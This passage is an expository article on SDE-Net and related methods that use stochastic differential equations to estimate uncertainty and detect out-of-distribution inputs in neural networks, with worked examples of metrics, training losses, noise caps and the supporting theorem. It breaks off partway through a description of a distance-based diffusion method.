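# Stochastic differential equations for uncertainty estimates and out-of-distribution detection in neural networks

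## Uncertainty, unfamiliar inputs and networks as differential equations

Uncertainty estimation measures how much trust a neural network's prediction deserves. Out-of-distribution detection is a related task that flags inputs unlike the network's training data, for which any prediction may be untrustworthy. One family of methods approaches both tasks by treating the network as a system whose state evolves from layer to layer and adding random noise to that evolution, so that several runs on the same input give different outputs. Kong, Sun and Zhang (2020) proposed a model of this kind in *SDE-Net*.

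A classifier of handwritten digits shows why detecting unfamiliar inputs is useful. It has ten outputs, one per digit, and converts any image into ten probabilities that sum to one, with no output for "not a digit". *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that misclassified only 1.69% of the test digits. When given greyscale photographs of everyday objects and animals, the network assigned an average probability of 87% to the digit it predicted. For images of pure random noise, the average was 91%. Kong and colleagues took an ordinary network with 99.5% accuracy on MNIST and set a confidence threshold that 95% of handwritten digits passed. About one in ten house numbers photographed from the street passed it too.

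An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, separate covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the possible labels stay the same, from semantic shift, in which new classes appear. Most work on OOD detection aims at semantic shift, and Yang and colleagues warn that a test set of outliers should share no labels with the training set. The house numbers break this rule because they show the same ten digits. A detector that rejects a photographed 7 may throw away a correct answer, whereas a photograph of a horse has no correct answer among the digits. In some settings, such as medical imaging, people do want a model to refuse anything that departs from its training data, so the house-number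 test has a use. But it measures sensitivity to a change of appearance, so a high score is weaker evidence that a detector can identify wholly new kinds of object as OOD.

Misclassification detection and calibration are easy to confuse with OOD detection, but both concern only ID inputs. Misclassification detection, also called failure prediction, looks for inputs that the network gets wrong, such as a handwritten 4 that it reads as a 9. Calibration concerns whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that 80 of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Because this is a property of ID data, a perfectly calibrated digit classifier may still be 99% confident that a picture of a horse is a particular digit.

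A classifier that is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs can be worse at recognising its own mistakes. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained two copies of an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 object classes. They trained one copy in the standard way and the other with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix copy was better than the standard copy at recognising MNIST digits as unfamiliar, but worse at giving low confidence to its own mistakes.

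### Two sources of uncertainty

A network's prediction can be uncertain for different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the task itself, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. If half of all readers take a hastily written digit for a 4 and the other half for a 9, the right output is 50% for each, however many digits the network trains on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. For example, a network trained on no sevens with a crossbar lacks knowledge of them, and some labelled examples would fix this. The distinction matters in active learning, where a model selects the examples that people should label next. Kong and colleagues point out that the useful labels are for inputs with high epistemic uncertainty and low aleatoric uncertainty, so labelling the ambiguous digit would help very little.

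A popular formula puts numbers on the split for any model that can give several random predictions for one input:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the single predictions + disagreement between them

Here "uncertainty" is Shannon entropy, which is 1 bit for two equally likely outcomes and 0 for a certain outcome. The average term represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement term represents epistemic uncertainty. If two runs both give 50% to "4" and 50% to "9", the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric because the runs agree. If instead one run gives 90% to "4" and 10% to "9", and the other gives the reverse, their average is still 50/50 and the total is still 1 bit, but each run has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement. Reporting only the averaged probabilities would hide this difference.

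Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate than the formula implies. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses a coin toss to argue that the boundary depends on the model of analysis. The toss is random to an ordinary observer, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance, and what had counted as aleatoric would then count as epistemic. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object that the first term of the sum is meant to capture the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, yet a model with limited data computes it, and its estimate can be very inaccurate. They also consider it misleading to claim, as is common, that aleatoric uncertainty stays constant away from the training data while epistemic uncertainty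 rises. Uncertainty-based OOD detection relies on a similar claim, so whether a given model's "epistemic" estimate rises on unfamiliar inputs should be tested case by case.

### The confidence score and how to grade a detector

The simplest detector in regular use does not make the split. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the probability that a classifier gives to its predicted class as a confidence score, and treated inputs with a low score as suspect. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" in their paper.

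The score comes from the softmax function, which turns the network's raw outputs z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential explains much of the overconfidence. With two classes, a gap of 2 between the raw outputs already gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Small changes in the raw outputs can therefore produce near-certainty, and the probabilities are rarely spread evenly, even for nonsense inputs. The method still works because a detector only has to rank inputs. The photographs averaged 87%, but most of the handwritten digits scored higher, so a high enough threshold separates most of one group from most of the other.

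The confidence score now serves mainly as a baseline for judging other detectors. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports a comparison of methods on a vision transformer, a common type of image network. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, the confidence score let through an average of 43% of outliers across six outlier sets, while energy, a score that uses all the raw outputs at once, let through 28%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the confidence score a useful baseline but not a sufficient safety mechanism.

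Such comparisons rely on a handful of measures, which usually treat ID inputs as the positive class. This confuses many readers. Under this convention, a true positive is an ID input that the detector accepts, and a true negative is an OOD input that it rejects.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Suppose three digits (ID) score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, and two photographs (OOD) score 0.90 and 0.60. The digit scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.80 and 0.90, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC doesn't require a threshold, and swapping the positive and negative classes doesn't change it if the sign of the score is also flipped.

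The true negative rate (TNR) at 95% true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unfamiliar inputs a detector rejects when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. If that threshold accepts 95 of 100 familiar digits and rejects 90 of 100 unfamiliar photographs, the TNR is 90%. Many papers report the complement, the false positive rate, which here is 10%.

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of positives that the detector accepts, and precision is the share of accepted inputs that are positive. In the example above, 95 digits and 10 photographs pass, so recall is 95% and precision is 95/105, about 90%. With 1,000 photographs and the same rejection rate, 100 photographs would pass and precision would drop to 95/195, about 49%, while the TNR stayed at 90%. AUPR therefore depends on the mix of inputs. It also depends on which class counts as positive,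 so papers report it both ways, as "AUPR in" with ID inputs positive and "AUPR out" with OOD inputs positive. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a digit classifier on a set of images that was 80% outliers, AUPR in was 76% and AUPR out was 98%, while AUROC was 91% whichever class was positive. A detector that guessed at random would have had an AUPR in of 20% and an AUPR out of 80%. Papers on misclassification detection also report two AUPR figures, one with correct predictions positive and one with errors positive.

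Expected calibration error (ECE) grades the probabilities themselves. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

ECE = Σ (bin size / n) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If 100 predictions at confidence 0.9 include 80 correct ones, and another 100 at confidence 0.6 include 58, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.02 and the ECE is 0.06, or 6%. Lower is better for ECE, unlike for the other measures. A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless for detection. For example, one that gives every input a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 50%. Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were far more overconfident than older, smaller ones, though *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern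 Neural Networks* (2021) found later families that were accurate and well calibrated.

### From residual layers to a noisy differential equation

The confidence score draws on a single pass through the network. To obtain disagreement one needs passes that differ, and the route that leads to SDE-Net starts from the residual network, or ResNet, in which each layer adds a correction to the state it receives:

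x(t+1) = x(t) + f(x(t), t)

Here x(t) is the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the input at layer t, and f is the small network inside that layer. Anyone who has solved a differential equation on a computer will recognise the pattern. Euler's method, the most basic solver, moves forward in steps of length Δt:

x(t+Δt) = x(t) + f(x(t), t) Δt

A residual layer is one such step with Δt = 1. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) spells out the limit: spread L layers over a fixed interval from 0 to T, so that each step has length T/L, and let L grow. The steps merge into a continuous curve that obeys

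dx/dt = f(x(t), t)

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a network whose hidden state changes continuously with depth, according to an equation learned from data. Solving the equation in more steps brings the result closer to the exact solution. For example, if dx/dt = f(x) = −x and x starts at 1, one Euler step to T = 1 gives 0, two steps give 0.25, four give 0.32 and a hundred give 0.366, while the exact solution is 0.368.

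In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) replaced six residual blocks of a digit classifier with a numerical solver for an ordinary differential equation. The new network had an error of 0.42% on MNIST with 0.22 million parameters, compared with 0.41% for the ResNet with 0.60 million. Their training method keeps memory use constant as depth grows because it recomputes the states backwards instead of storing them.

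A ResNet approaches a neural ODE only if each layer's correction shrinks as layers are added and neighbouring layers do similar things. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) derives a tight bound on the gap between the two and shows that the bound does not go to zero with depth when the layers do not change smoothly from one to the next. A trained ResNet therefore does not necessarily approximate a neural ODE. This matters little for the models discussed here, which start from the differential equation and then discretise it.

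Once training has fixed the function f in a neural ODE, the starting state determines the whole curve, so the same image always produces the same ten probabilities. Those probabilities can express aleatoric uncertainty, such as a 50/50 split between 4 and 9, but there is no spread between runs from which to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

Older methods estimate uncertainty by varying the network's weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of single values, and training updates this distribution from a prior to a posterior. Its predictions are averages over weights drawn from the posterior, which can usually only be approximated for large networks. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random initializations. It uses the average of their outputs as the prediction and their disagreement as the uncertainty,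 but this requires training every network in the ensemble.

A neural stochastic differential equation, or neural SDE, keeps one set of weights and puts the randomness into the path of the hidden state. The source of randomness is Brownian motion, the continuous random process that physicists use for the jitter of small particles. Kong and colleagues define it by three properties. The process W starts at zero. Its change between times s and t follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance t − s. And its changes over separate stretches of time are independent. Variance grows in proportion to time, so the typical distance travelled grows with the square root of time: a quarter of the time gives half the spread. Adding this process to the neural ODE gives

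dx = f(x, t) dt + g(x, t) dW

The first term, the drift, is deterministic and produces the prediction. The factor g is the diffusion, which scales the noise. Image-generating diffusion models use related mathematics to turn noise into pictures. The equation is written without dividing by dt because a Brownian path is too jagged to have a rate of change at any moment.

Computers simulate it with the Euler-Maruyama scheme, which is Euler's method plus a random kick at each step:

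x_{k+1} = x_k + f(x_k, t_k) Δt + g √Δt Z_k

Each Z_k is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Scaling the noise by √Δt keeps its total variance independent of the step size. With no drift and a constant g, N steps of length T/N give a total variance of g²T, however large N is. If the noise were scaled by Δt instead, the total variance would shrink towards zero as the steps got finer. Each step takes about as much computation as one residual layer plus the drawing of random numbers, and Kong and colleagues treat the number of steps as equivalent to the number of layers.

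In the toy case, f(x) = −x from x = 1 in four steps, the answer without noise is always 0.32. With g = 0.1, repeated runs scatter around 0.32 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the prediction changes little. With g = 2, the standard deviation is about 1.4 and a single run is almost uninformative. The size of g thus determines whether runs agree. If g were the same for every input, familiar and unfamiliar images would receive the same noise, and the scatter would be a poor guide to which was which. Nothing in the equation makes g small on a handwritten 3 and large on a horse, so the network has to learn this in training.

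## How SDE-Net turns noise into an uncertainty estimate

SDE-Net learns the two terms of the stochastic differential equation with separate networks, a drift net f and a diffusion net g. Kong and colleagues train g to give small values on training inputs and large values on artificial outliers. If g also gives large values on real outliers, a model trained on handwritten digits will produce similar outputs each time it is run on a handwritten 3, but its outputs for a picture of a horse will vary widely between runs.

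### The path of an input through the network

The input layer h₁ turns an image into the starting state x₀. For MNIST, h₁ consists of three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and shrink a digit of 28 by 28 pixels to a stack of 6 by 6 feature maps. The drift net and the diffusion net then update this state with the Euler-Maruyama scheme, using g(x₀) as the noise factor at every step. Kong and colleagues take six steps for images because SDE-Net replaces six residual blocks of the ResNet they compare it with. The output layer h₂, a fully connected layer, turns the last state into one raw output per class, and softmax turns these into probabilities. In regression, where the answer is a number such as the release year of a song, the model outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution. In both cases, a single run is enough to give a probability distribution,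 which represents aleatoric uncertainty.

The drift net for images has two convolutional layers and returns a correction of the same shape as the state. All six steps use the same weights, because a differential equation has a single function f and every Euler step evaluates it. In a ResNet, each layer has its own weights. The time t enters f as an extra input, so the correction can still vary with depth. Sharing weights also makes the model smaller. On MNIST, SDE-Net has 0.28 million parameters, including those of the diffusion net, compared with 0.58 million for the ResNet.

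The diffusion net has two convolutional layers for MNIST and three for SVHN, the collection of photographed house numbers. It ends in a single sigmoid unit, which produces a number s between 0 and 1, and a constant σ_max scales the result:

g(x₀) = σ_max × s(x₀)

This one number multiplies the noise in every coordinate of the state, so it can indicate that an input as a whole is unfamiliar but cannot identify the specific feature responsible, such as an odd crossbar on an otherwise normal 7.

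In the general equation, g may depend on the current state and on time. Kong and colleagues let it depend only on x₀, which makes training easier and which they consider usually sufficient. The network then needs to compute g only once per input. This restriction also prevents a feedback loop in which noise moves a familiar digit's state into a region where g is larger, which adds more noise. *Delay-SDE-net* (Eggen and Midtfjord, 2023), which adapts SDE-Net to time series, uses a similar restriction for a numerical reason. The Milstein scheme, a more accurate solver, adds a correction to Euler-Maruyama for how g changes with the state. If g does not depend on the current state, this correction is zero and the two schemes are identical.

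The disadvantage is that the uncertainty estimate depends on the features that h₁ extracts. If h₁ maps an outlier to nearly the same x₀ as a handwritten 3, then g is nearly the same for both, and so is the noise.

The factor g scales the Brownian motion, so the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to g and its variance to g². Over the whole path, the variance is g²T if g is constant, or the integral of g² over time if g changes. Kong and colleagues loosely describe g as the variance of the Brownian motion.

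Even g²T is only the variance of the noise that enters the network. The variance of the final state can be smaller or larger, because later drift steps can shrink or amplify noise added in earlier ones. In the earlier toy case with g = 0.1, the noise that enters has a total standard deviation of 0.1, but the final states have a standard deviation of only about 0.07 because the drift pulls every path towards zero.

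### Separate losses for prediction and noise

The objective has three terms:

min over f of E[L(x_T)] + min over g of E[g(x₀)] on training data + max over g of E[g(x̃₀)] on pseudo-OOD data

Here E stands for an average and L is the task loss. For a classifier, L is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. Pseudo-OOD data are artificial or borrowed outliers used in training. By default, Kong and colleagues make them by adding Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 4 to training inputs. The noise is added to the image itself, before h₁, although the notation could suggest that it is added to the hidden state. The last two terms involve only g, so minimizing them means making the average of g on training data, minus its average on pseudo-OOD data, as small as possible.

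One iteration of the training algorithm goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images and pass it through h₁ to get the starting states x₀.
2. Compute g(x₀) and take the six noisy steps, with fresh random numbers at each step.
3. Pass the final states through h₂, compute the task loss, and use it to update h₁, f and h₂.
4. Draw a batch of pseudo-OOD images and pass both batches through h₁.
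5. Update g so as to lower g(x₀) − g(x̃₀).

The task loss never updates g. Noise generally makes predictions on training images worse, so the task loss would tend to drive g towards zero everywhere. The loss for g never updates h₁, so the features from h₁ are trained only for classification. In step 2, however, g still affects f and h₂, which learn under the noise that g currently assigns to the training images.

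The loss for g trains it to separate clean inputs from artificial outliers, and contains no class labels, predictions or Brownian motion. Eggen and Midtfjord describe their own version as a classifier for ID and OOD data. The Brownian noise carries this detector's output into the prediction. When g is large, the final states scatter, the predictions differ between runs, and the averaged probabilities flatten. g therefore has to detect that an input is unfamiliar before the first noisy step, because the stochastic differential equation does not detect this itself.

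When Kong and colleagues left out this training, detection fell to about the level of an ordinary network. They also trained SDE-Net on toy data from a mixture of two Gaussians and mapped the noise level it assigned to each point. The noise was low where the training points lay and high elsewhere.

If g is already a detector, one could threshold g(x₀) directly and skip the simulation. Adding the noise combines uncertainty about the class and uncertainty about the input in a single set of class probabilities. Any later step that relies on class probabilities can use them without change.

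Under this loss, the ideal g is either zero or its maximum. Suppose 60% of the inputs with a certain appearance are training inputs and 40% are pseudo-outliers. Their contribution to the loss is proportional to 0.6g − 0.4g = 0.2g, which is lowest at g = 0. If the shares are reversed, it is −0.2g, which is lowest when g is at its maximum. A classifier trained with the usual logarithmic loss would instead output 0.4 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, the actual shares of outliers. Eggen and Midtfjord use a loss of the same form as SDE-Net's and interpret the sigmoid output as the probability that an input is OOD, but such a loss does not make the output a calibrated probability. A real network with limited training also gives intermediate values, which may still rank inputs usefully.

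### Noisy inputs as artificial outliers

Kong and colleagues took their recipe for outliers from *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* (Hafner, Tran and colleagues, 2018), a paper about Bayesian neural networks. The usual prior for such a network is an independent Gaussian for each weight, which does little to control what the network outputs far from its training data. Hafner and colleagues therefore placed a prior on inputs and outputs instead. For a noisy copy x̃ = x + ε of a training input, the prior asks for a wide output distribution, and the training loss becomes

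loss = −E[ln p(y | x)] + γ E[KL(wide distribution ‖ model's distribution at x̃)]

The first term rewards accurate predictions on the training data. In the second, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and γ sets the term's weight. Hafner and colleagues centre the wide distribution on the true answer y for the original input, so the model learns to give a sensible prediction for the noisy copy, but with high uncertainty.

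The space outside the training data is unbounded, so no one can sample it evenly. Hafner and colleagues hypothesized that high uncertainty near the boundary of the training data is enough and will spread to everything beyond it. They illustrated this with a noisy sine curve, with training points only in two bands. A standard Bayesian neural network was overconfident outside the bands, but one with the noise contrastive prior was not.

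The paper's appendix describes a close forerunner of g, in which one network outputs both a prediction and the probability that the input is OOD. The model uses the prediction if the input is in-distribution and a fixed wide distribution if it is not. Training treats clean inputs as in-distribution and noisy copies of them as OOD. SDE-Net keeps the learned detector but trains it with a different loss, and it replaces the fixed wide distribution with Brownian noise in the hidden state.

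Hafner and colleagues tested input noise with variances from 0.1 to 1.0 on a task of predicting flight delays from eight variables. At every variance, their Bayesian network had a lower prediction error with the noise contrastive prior than without it. This suggests that the method doesn't need a carefully chosen noise size for tables with a few columns, but SDE-Net's variance of 4 is outside the tested range, and images have far more dimensions.

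Eggen and Midtfjord object that Gaussian noise doesn't guarantee outliers, since a noisy copy can land among the training data. They describe SDE-Net's noise as having variance 1, where Kong and colleagues report 4, but the objection holds for either value when the input has few dimensions. Suppose the input is a single number and the training inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Adding noise of variance 4 gives pseudo-outliers with variance 5. The two densities cross at about ±1.42, so the ideal g is zero between these points and at its maximum outside them. About 16% of training inputs then receive the maximum noise, and about 47% of the pseudo-outliers receive none.

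Eggen and Midtfjord instead use soft Brownian offset, which starts from a training point and keeps adding small amounts of noise until the result is at least a set distance from every training point. The user has to choose that distance, which has to grow quickly with the number of dimensions.

The overlap almost disappears when there are many dimensions. With 90 independent features of the kind just described, the average squared feature would be close to 1 for nearly every training input and close to 5 for nearly every noisy copy, so a detector could separate the two with almost no mistakes.

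Images have the opposite problem, because the artificial outliers may be too far from the training data. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two clean images can be at most √784 = 28 apart, while noise with a standard deviation of 2 per pixel moves an image by about 2 × 28 = 56. The boundary hypothesis is about uncertainty spreading outwards from the edge of the training data, but g is trained on distant outliers and must then recognise much closer ones, such as a horse or a house number. The loss does not determine where between clean digits and noisy ones the uncertainty should rise, so a detector that responded only to noise would achieve a low loss and miss the horse. Hafner and colleagues had suggested correlated noise for images, such as blends of two training examples, which would stay closer to the data.

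Kong and colleagues also tried using a real dataset as the source of outliers. They warn that this requires choosing the dataset carefully to avoid overfitting, where the detector recognises only the kind of outlier it was trained on.

### The noise cap

Without an upper limit on g, the objective would have no minimum, because the loss for g keeps falling as g grows on the outliers. Kong and colleagues point out that this would make the solution explode and training unstable. The theorem that guarantees a solution limits how steeply f and g may change, but it does not set the size of the noise. The cap σ_max does, and it is a hyperparameter, which the user chooses instead of learning it in training.

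For images, Kong and colleagues set the cap to 20 for MNIST and 5 for SVHN during training, then raised it to 500 for both at test time. For regression, they started at 0.01 and raised the cap to 0.5 halfway through training.

Starting with a low cap makes sense because g's sigmoid unit outputs values around 0.5 before training. On MNIST, a cap of 20 therefore gives g ≈ 10 on every digit. A cap of 500 would give g ≈ 250, and f and h₂ would have almost no signal to learn from. As g falls on the training images, the noise on them fades and the classifier can learn more or less normally.

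At test time, the higher cap multiplies the noise on every input, by 25 for MNIST and by 100 for SVHN. It does not change the order in which g ranks inputs. It does change which inputs get enough noise to disturb the prediction, as these examples for MNIST show:

| Sigmoid output s | g with training cap 20 | g with test cap 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 250 |

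An input with s = 0.01 might be almost unaffected by the noise under the training cap but become unreadable under the test cap. The cap therefore controls the detector's sensitivity, and a high cap is safe only if s is extremely small on familiar inputs. On MNIST it probably was that small, since SDE-Net still classified 99.4% of the test digits correctly. But f and h₂ were never trained with noise as strong as an outlier receives at test time, so an outlier's probabilities reflect how those layers happen to respond to such strong noise.

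Eggen and Midtfjord choose the scale for the epistemic part of the noise less arbitrarily. They either set it from knowledge of the artificial outliers or tune it on separate validation data so that the predicted variance matches the squared errors on that data.

### From ten runs to an uncertainty estimate

During training, each image takes one random path per iteration. A single path gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the average task loss, and the image takes a new path every time it comes up, which on MNIST happens 40 times. At test time Kong and colleagues run each input ten times and compute two quantities for a classifier:

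aleatoric uncertainty = average over runs of H[p(y | x_T)]

epistemic uncertainty = Var(x_T)

Here H is Shannon entropy and p(y | x_T) is the set of class probabilities from one run. In regression, the average predicted variance replaces the average entropy.

The aleatoric formula is the first term of the entropy sum from the previous section, but the epistemic formula, Var(x_T), is not the second. The second, the disagreement term, compares the class probabilities of different runs and is measured in bits. Var(x_T) measures the spread of the hidden state before h₂, with one variance for each coordinate, so it has different units from the entropy and cannot be added to it. It can also overstate the uncertainty of the prediction, because noise that moves the state only in directions h₂ ignores can make Var(x_T) large even though every run gives the same answer.

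Suppose a network chooses between two classes, A and B, and the logit, the difference between the two raw outputs, is 4 in favour of A. Without noise, the probability of A is about 0.98. If noise gives the logit a standard deviation of 0.1, as it might for a familiar input, the logit stays between about 3.8 and 4.2 in most runs, and the average probability of A is still about 0.98.

With a standard deviation of 10, the logit is positive in about two thirds of the runs and negative in the rest. It is usually far from zero, so most single runs are nearly certain of A or nearly certain of B. Their average is about 0.65 for A. Splitting the uncertainty by the entropy formula gives:

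| Noise in the logit | Average probability of A | Average entropy of single runs | Disagreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.13 bits | almost 0 |
| Standard deviation 10 | 0.65 | 0.17 bits | 0.76 bits |

The aleatoric term hardly changes, and nearly all of the added uncertainty appears as disagreement between runs, as intended. A single run on an outlier is therefore no less overconfident than an ordinary classifier, and only comparing several runs reveals the problem.

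Ten runs give a rough estimate of that average. With the larger noise, the probability of A varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.44, so the average of ten has a standard error of 0.44/√10, or about 0.14. One set of ten runs could easily give 0.51 and the next 0.79. Halving the error would take forty runs. This error matters less for detection, because the average only has to fall clearly below the 0.98 of a familiar input. It would come close to 0.98 only if all ten runs favoured A, which happens about 1.5% of the time. Ten runs can therefore be enough to flag an input, but they are too few to measure its confidence precisely.

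In their OOD tests on image classifiers, Kong and colleagues scored each input by the probability of the predicted class, the confidence score of Hendrycks and Gimpel. They used this score instead of Var(x_T) to compare all methods on the same terms. It mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. An ambiguous digit that gets 0.65 on every run has the same score as an outlier whose runs scatter between 0 and 1 and average 0.65. The image results therefore test whether the noise from g lowers confidence on outliers, but they are not direct evidence that Var(x_T) measures epistemic uncertainty.

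In regression the score is closer to the theory, since Kong and colleagues detect outliers by the variance of the predicted mean across runs. This quantity has the same units as the predicted variance σ², so the two can be compared directly. Kong and colleagues do so in active learning, with a rule from Hafner and colleagues. The chance of choosing an input for labelling is proportional to

(1 + Var[μ(x)] / σ²(x))²

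where μ is the predicted mean. If the runs disagree with a variance of 4 and the predicted noise in the answer has a variance of 1, the expression equals 25. If the noise in the answer has a variance of 16, it is about 1.6. The rule thus makes the model 16 times as likely to request a label for the first input, even though its runs disagree equally about both.

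## What the mathematics proves

The only theorem in the SDE-Net paper guarantees that the model's stochastic differential equation has exactly one solution, a property that any use of the equation assumes. The theorem does not show that the noise is larger on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

### One solution for every starting state

The theorem of Kong and colleagues assumes that drift and diffusion are Lipschitz, which means that neither changes too steeply. There has to be a constant C such that

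‖f(x, t) − f(y, t)‖ + ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ C ‖x − y‖

for all states x and y and all times t. Then, for every starting state x₀, exactly one continuous random process satisfies

x_t = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(x_s, s) ds + g(x₀) W_t

and depends at each moment only on the noise up to that moment. The process also has a finite second moment: the largest squared size it reaches before any time T has a finite average.

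Without a global Lipschitz condition, a differential equation may not have a solution for all time, or may have more than one. The solution of dx/dt = x² from x = 1 is 1/(1 − t), which reaches infinity at t = 1. The equation dx/dt = 2√x from x = 0 can be solved by both x = 0 and x = t². Common activation functions, such as the sigmoid and the ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), rule out such cases.

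The proof is a standard one. For uniqueness, suppose that two solutions start at x₀ and receive the same noise. The term g(x₀)W_t is the same in both, so it cancels when one subtracts them, and the gap between them can grow only through the drift:

|x_t − y_t| ≤ B ∫₀ᵗ |x_s − y_s| ds

where B is the Lipschitz constant of f. Gronwall's lemma says that a quantity that never exceeds A + B times its own integral stays below A·exp(Bt). Here A = 0, so the gap is zero.

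Kong and colleagues use Picard iteration to prove that a solution exists. They put a first guess for the path into the right-hand side of the equation, which gives a second path, then put that path in, and so on. At round n, the gap between successive paths is at most a constant times (BT)ⁿ/n!. With B = 5 and T = 1, this factor is 26 at the fifth round but 0.00004 at the twentieth, so the paths converge to a limit that solves the equation.

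The published proof does not derive the finite second moment. The missing step is short if the drift at the zero state stays below some constant K up to time T. Gronwall's lemma then bounds the path by (|x₀| + KT + g(x₀)·max|W|)·exp(BT), which has a finite second moment because the squared maximum of a Brownian path has a finite mean.

In this argument, g(x₀) is a fixed number, so the proof would work equally well for a diffusion net that gave no noise to a picture of a horse and maximum noise to every handwritten digit. The theorem therefore does not show whether the noise grows with distance from the training data. It also applies to the continuous equation, whereas in practice SDE-Net takes a few Euler-Maruyama steps, which always produce an answer.

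### The drift also shapes the spread

A linear drift shows how far the drift can shrink or amplify the noise that g lets in:

dx = a x dt + g dW

Noise that enters at time s is multiplied by exp(a(T − s)) before the end. The kicks at different times are independent, so their variances add up to

Var(x_T) = g² (exp(2aT) − 1) / (2a)

At T = 1, the factor multiplying g² in Var(x_T) is 0.43 for a = −1, 1 without drift, and 3.19 for a = 1. A model with a = 1 and g = 0.1 therefore has about the same spread as a model with a = −1 and g = 0.27. If the drift stretches differences around one input and shrinks them around another, Var(x_T) can differ between the two inputs even though g is the same for both.

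The Lipschitz condition does limit this effect, although Kong and colleagues do not say so. For a state with one coordinate and variance v,

dv/dt = g² + 2 Cov(x, f(x, t))

If f has Lipschitz constant C, the covariance lies between −Cv and Cv, so

g² (1 − exp(−2CT)) / (2C) ≤ Var(x_T) ≤ g² (exp(2CT) − 1) / (2C)

The same bounds hold for the average variance per coordinate when there are many coordinates. For C = 1, the two linear examples give the extreme factors, 0.43 and 3.19, and any other drift with that constant gives a factor between them.

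An outlier is therefore certain to have a larger Var(x_T) than a familiar input if its g is more than exp(CT) times as large. At T = 1, the required ratio is 2.7 for C = 1 and 148 for C = 5. A sigmoid can produce ratios this large, since outputs of 0.001 and 0.5 differ by a factor of 500. So the mathematics supports the inference from a large g to a widely scattered hidden state, but it doesn't establish whether g is large on real outliers.

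### Why fitting the data removes the noise

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Infinitely Deep Bayesian Neural Networks with Stochastic Differential Equations*, warn against learning the diffusion g from the data in the same way as the drift f. If one fits both together by maximizing the average log-likelihood, the diffusion approaches zero, because the drift alone can fit the training data and little else constrains the diffusion. Djeumou, Neary and Topcu (2023), in *How to Learn and Generalize From Three Minutes of Data*, give the same warning but cite Xu and colleagues for it, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

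Xu and colleagues state this diffusion collapse without proof, but it is easy to verify. Suppose the correct answer is y and the final state has mean m and variance v. The average squared error is then

(m − y)² + v

A flexible drift can make m equal to y, which leaves only v in the loss, and v is smallest when g is zero. Classifiers behave similarly because cross-entropy is a convex function of the raw outputs, so the average loss of scattered outputs is at least as high as the loss at their mean. For two classes, a logit of 4 in favour of the right class gives a loss of 0.02. Two runs with logits of 14 and −6 also have a mean logit of 4, but their average loss is 3.0, nearly all of it from the second run.

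The diffusion does not always vanish. If a model uses the spread of x_T to predict how the answers scatter, and the answers scatter around the best curve with variance s², maximum likelihood sets the variance of x_T to s². But the diffusion has then learned aleatoric uncertainty. Whichever form the likelihood takes, it contains terms only for training inputs, so the value of g on an out-of-distribution input, such as a horse, depends on how the network extrapolates.

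Several methods can prevent collapse. SDE-Net trains g with a separate loss, which works to the extent that the artificial outliers resemble real ones.

Xu and colleagues instead put the noise on the weights and fix its strength (the diffusion) in advance, so training cannot shrink it. They train the drift under a penalty for departing from a prior over weight paths. Every input gets the same noise, so any difference in spread between inputs has to come from how the network responds to it.

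Djeumou and colleagues, who model physical systems such as drones, tie the diffusion to Euclidean distance from the training data. A network η gives each point a number between 0 and 1, and a monotonic function of η scales the noise up to a chosen maximum. Three loss terms shape η:

- One penalizes any slope of η at a training point.
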